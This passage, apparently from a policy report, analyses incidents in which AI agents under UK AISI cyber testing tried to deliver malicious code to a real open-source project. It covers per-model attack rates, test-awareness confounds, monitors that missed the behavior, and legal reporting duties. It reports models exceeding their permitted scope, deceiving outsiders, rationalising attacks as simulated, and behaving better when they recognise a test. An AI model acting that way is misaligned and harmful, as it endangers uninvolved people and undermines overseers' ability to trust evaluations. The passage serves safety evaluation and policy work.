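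Other models had similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
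| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped short of an attack, so it might go further where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

### Why newer Claude models behaved better

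The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better in UK AISI's challenges, but UK AISI says it can't be confident why. The newer models were much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs, so they may have behaved well because they recognized the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic has published its own analysis of the British incident. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers the four other incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, which is close to what UK AISI found.

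Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and it suggests that changes in training were responsible, which is a more favorable explanation than UK AISI's. It reports that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. The two explanations are compatible, because Anthropic was explaining a decline in biased reasoning and UK AISI a decline in attacks. Better training and better recognition of tests could both have contributed to the improvement.

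When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic doesn't know how far the results apply to real systems. Their rate was 1% or less in UK AISI's challenges, so the measured rate depends heavily on the scenario.

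The two organizations differ more on where the biased reasoning came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning during training but no increase as training went on, which it takes as a sign that its training exercises don't directly encourage such reasoning. Unlike UK AISI, Anthropic has the training records, but neither organization claims to have found the cause.

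### Classifying the case

UK AISI said it was treating the matter as "a serious security incident," according to Out-Law News, a law firm's news service. That description doesn't make it a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act.

The case is a hazard under the OECD's definitions because it was a near miss. The maintainer lost some time, but that probably isn't a harm on the OECD's list. A plausible route to harm is much easier to show here than in the blackmail study, because the agent had sent real malicious code to a real project and only one person had to make a mistake. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1633*, which fits its practice of counting near harms as incidents.

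Whether customers face the same risk depends on what they can buy. UK AISI says the tested configurations were not commercially available, but iTnews reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organizations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its more widely available model, Fable 5. If so, those organizations have something closer to the tested model than UK AISI's statement suggests. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But security teams often attack their own systems to test them, so Anthropic's assessment may not apply to these customers.

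California's SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report. Because no harm was found, only the law's deception category could apply. Mythos 5 clearly used deceptive techniques, and the exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have applied, because UK AISI had designed the test to measure hacking and didn't anticipate the deception. But the category only covers deception of a model's developer, and the people Mythos 5 deceived were strangers.

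The catastrophic-risk requirement is another obstacle. If the successful attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold, a failed attempt on one open-source project is very unlikely to. A regulator could still reasonably argue that malicious code in a popular open-source project might reach a huge number of computers, so the same conduct toward another target could be disastrous.

The EU rules also did not require a report, because nobody found any harm. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had seriously damaged users' systems, the developer might have had to report it in the EU. California still would not have required a report unless the deception category applied, somebody was injured or the damage was enormous.

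### Whose incident it was

UK AISI allowed the internet access, switched off the filters, made the mistakes in the prompts and didn't watch the agents closely enough. It accepts that its choices enabled the behavior to some degree, and it has to explain them. But Anthropic and OpenAI trained the models that targeted outsiders without being told to, and they have to explain that behavior.

Anthropic takes a similar view of its own four incidents, in which a misconfiguration left internet access open in tests built by an outside partner. It believes proper isolation would have prevented them, but also says Claude should behave appropriately when other protections fail. Axios reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar case at its testing partner Irregular, where models with accidental internet access broke into a real website. UK AISI granted internet access on purpose, so it has more responsibility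 for exposing outsiders than a tester that connects a model to the internet by accident.

Their practical duties can be divided the same way. The tester has the logs and can stop the agents, so it should contain the damage and warn the people affected, as UK AISI did. The developer can retrain the model and search its records for the same behavior when customers used the model.

SB 53 and the AI Act's incident rules require only developers and providers to report incidents. UK AISI was neither, so it had no duty to report, though it could have used California's portal for reports from the public. If a tester kept a similar event quiet, the model's developer might never learn that there was anything to investigate.

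### When the developers became aware

UK AISI discovered the behavior on July 28, and its findings were public by August 4. Anthropic and OpenAI must have known by about August 4, because UK AISI said when it disclosed the findings that it was working closely with both companies. OpenAI also confirmed the findings, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. If SB 53 had required a report, the deadline would have been August 12 for a developer that learned of the incident on July 28, and August 19 for one that learned of it on August 4.

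Anthropic might have been able to find out sooner. If UK AISI used Mythos 5 through Anthropic's own service, Anthropic's computers were processing the agent's requests from July 25. A regulator that applied constructive knowledge could then ask whether a careful developer would have noticed, which depends partly on the monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. It also found that another type of monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed Anthropic's own Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

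On the notice view, when Anthropic heard about the British test may not matter much. By July 30, Anthropic had disclosed its own incident with Mythos 5, a model it had released in June. So it already knew from its own records that a released model had attacked real systems in a cyber test, and had reason to check for more cases.

### What the case means for simulated tests

In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while calling them simulated. A tester therefore can't assume that a model would have treated a real target better just because it wrote that its target was fake. Some critics dismiss simulated results because a model may misbehave only because nothing is at stake, but the incident is strong evidence against applying that argument to every test. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, which was real, that a model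 thought it was in a simulation.

The experiments also give testers a reason not to rely on a model's answers about what it would do. Mythos 5 could usually identify the harm when asked, but it continued the attack when it returned to its task. A test made up only of such questions would have made the model look much safer than it was.

However, UK AISI built its 100 challenges after the incident and modeled them on it. Reproducing a known failure is easier than predicting a new one, and Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic says it had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Its simulations therefore made the model look safer than it was, whereas critics usually complain that simulations exaggerate the danger.

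The incident is much weaker evidence about the blackmail study. The agents in the incident were working on a difficult hacking task with the filters off, which is very different from managing an executive's email. UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings apply beyond cybersecurity challenges.
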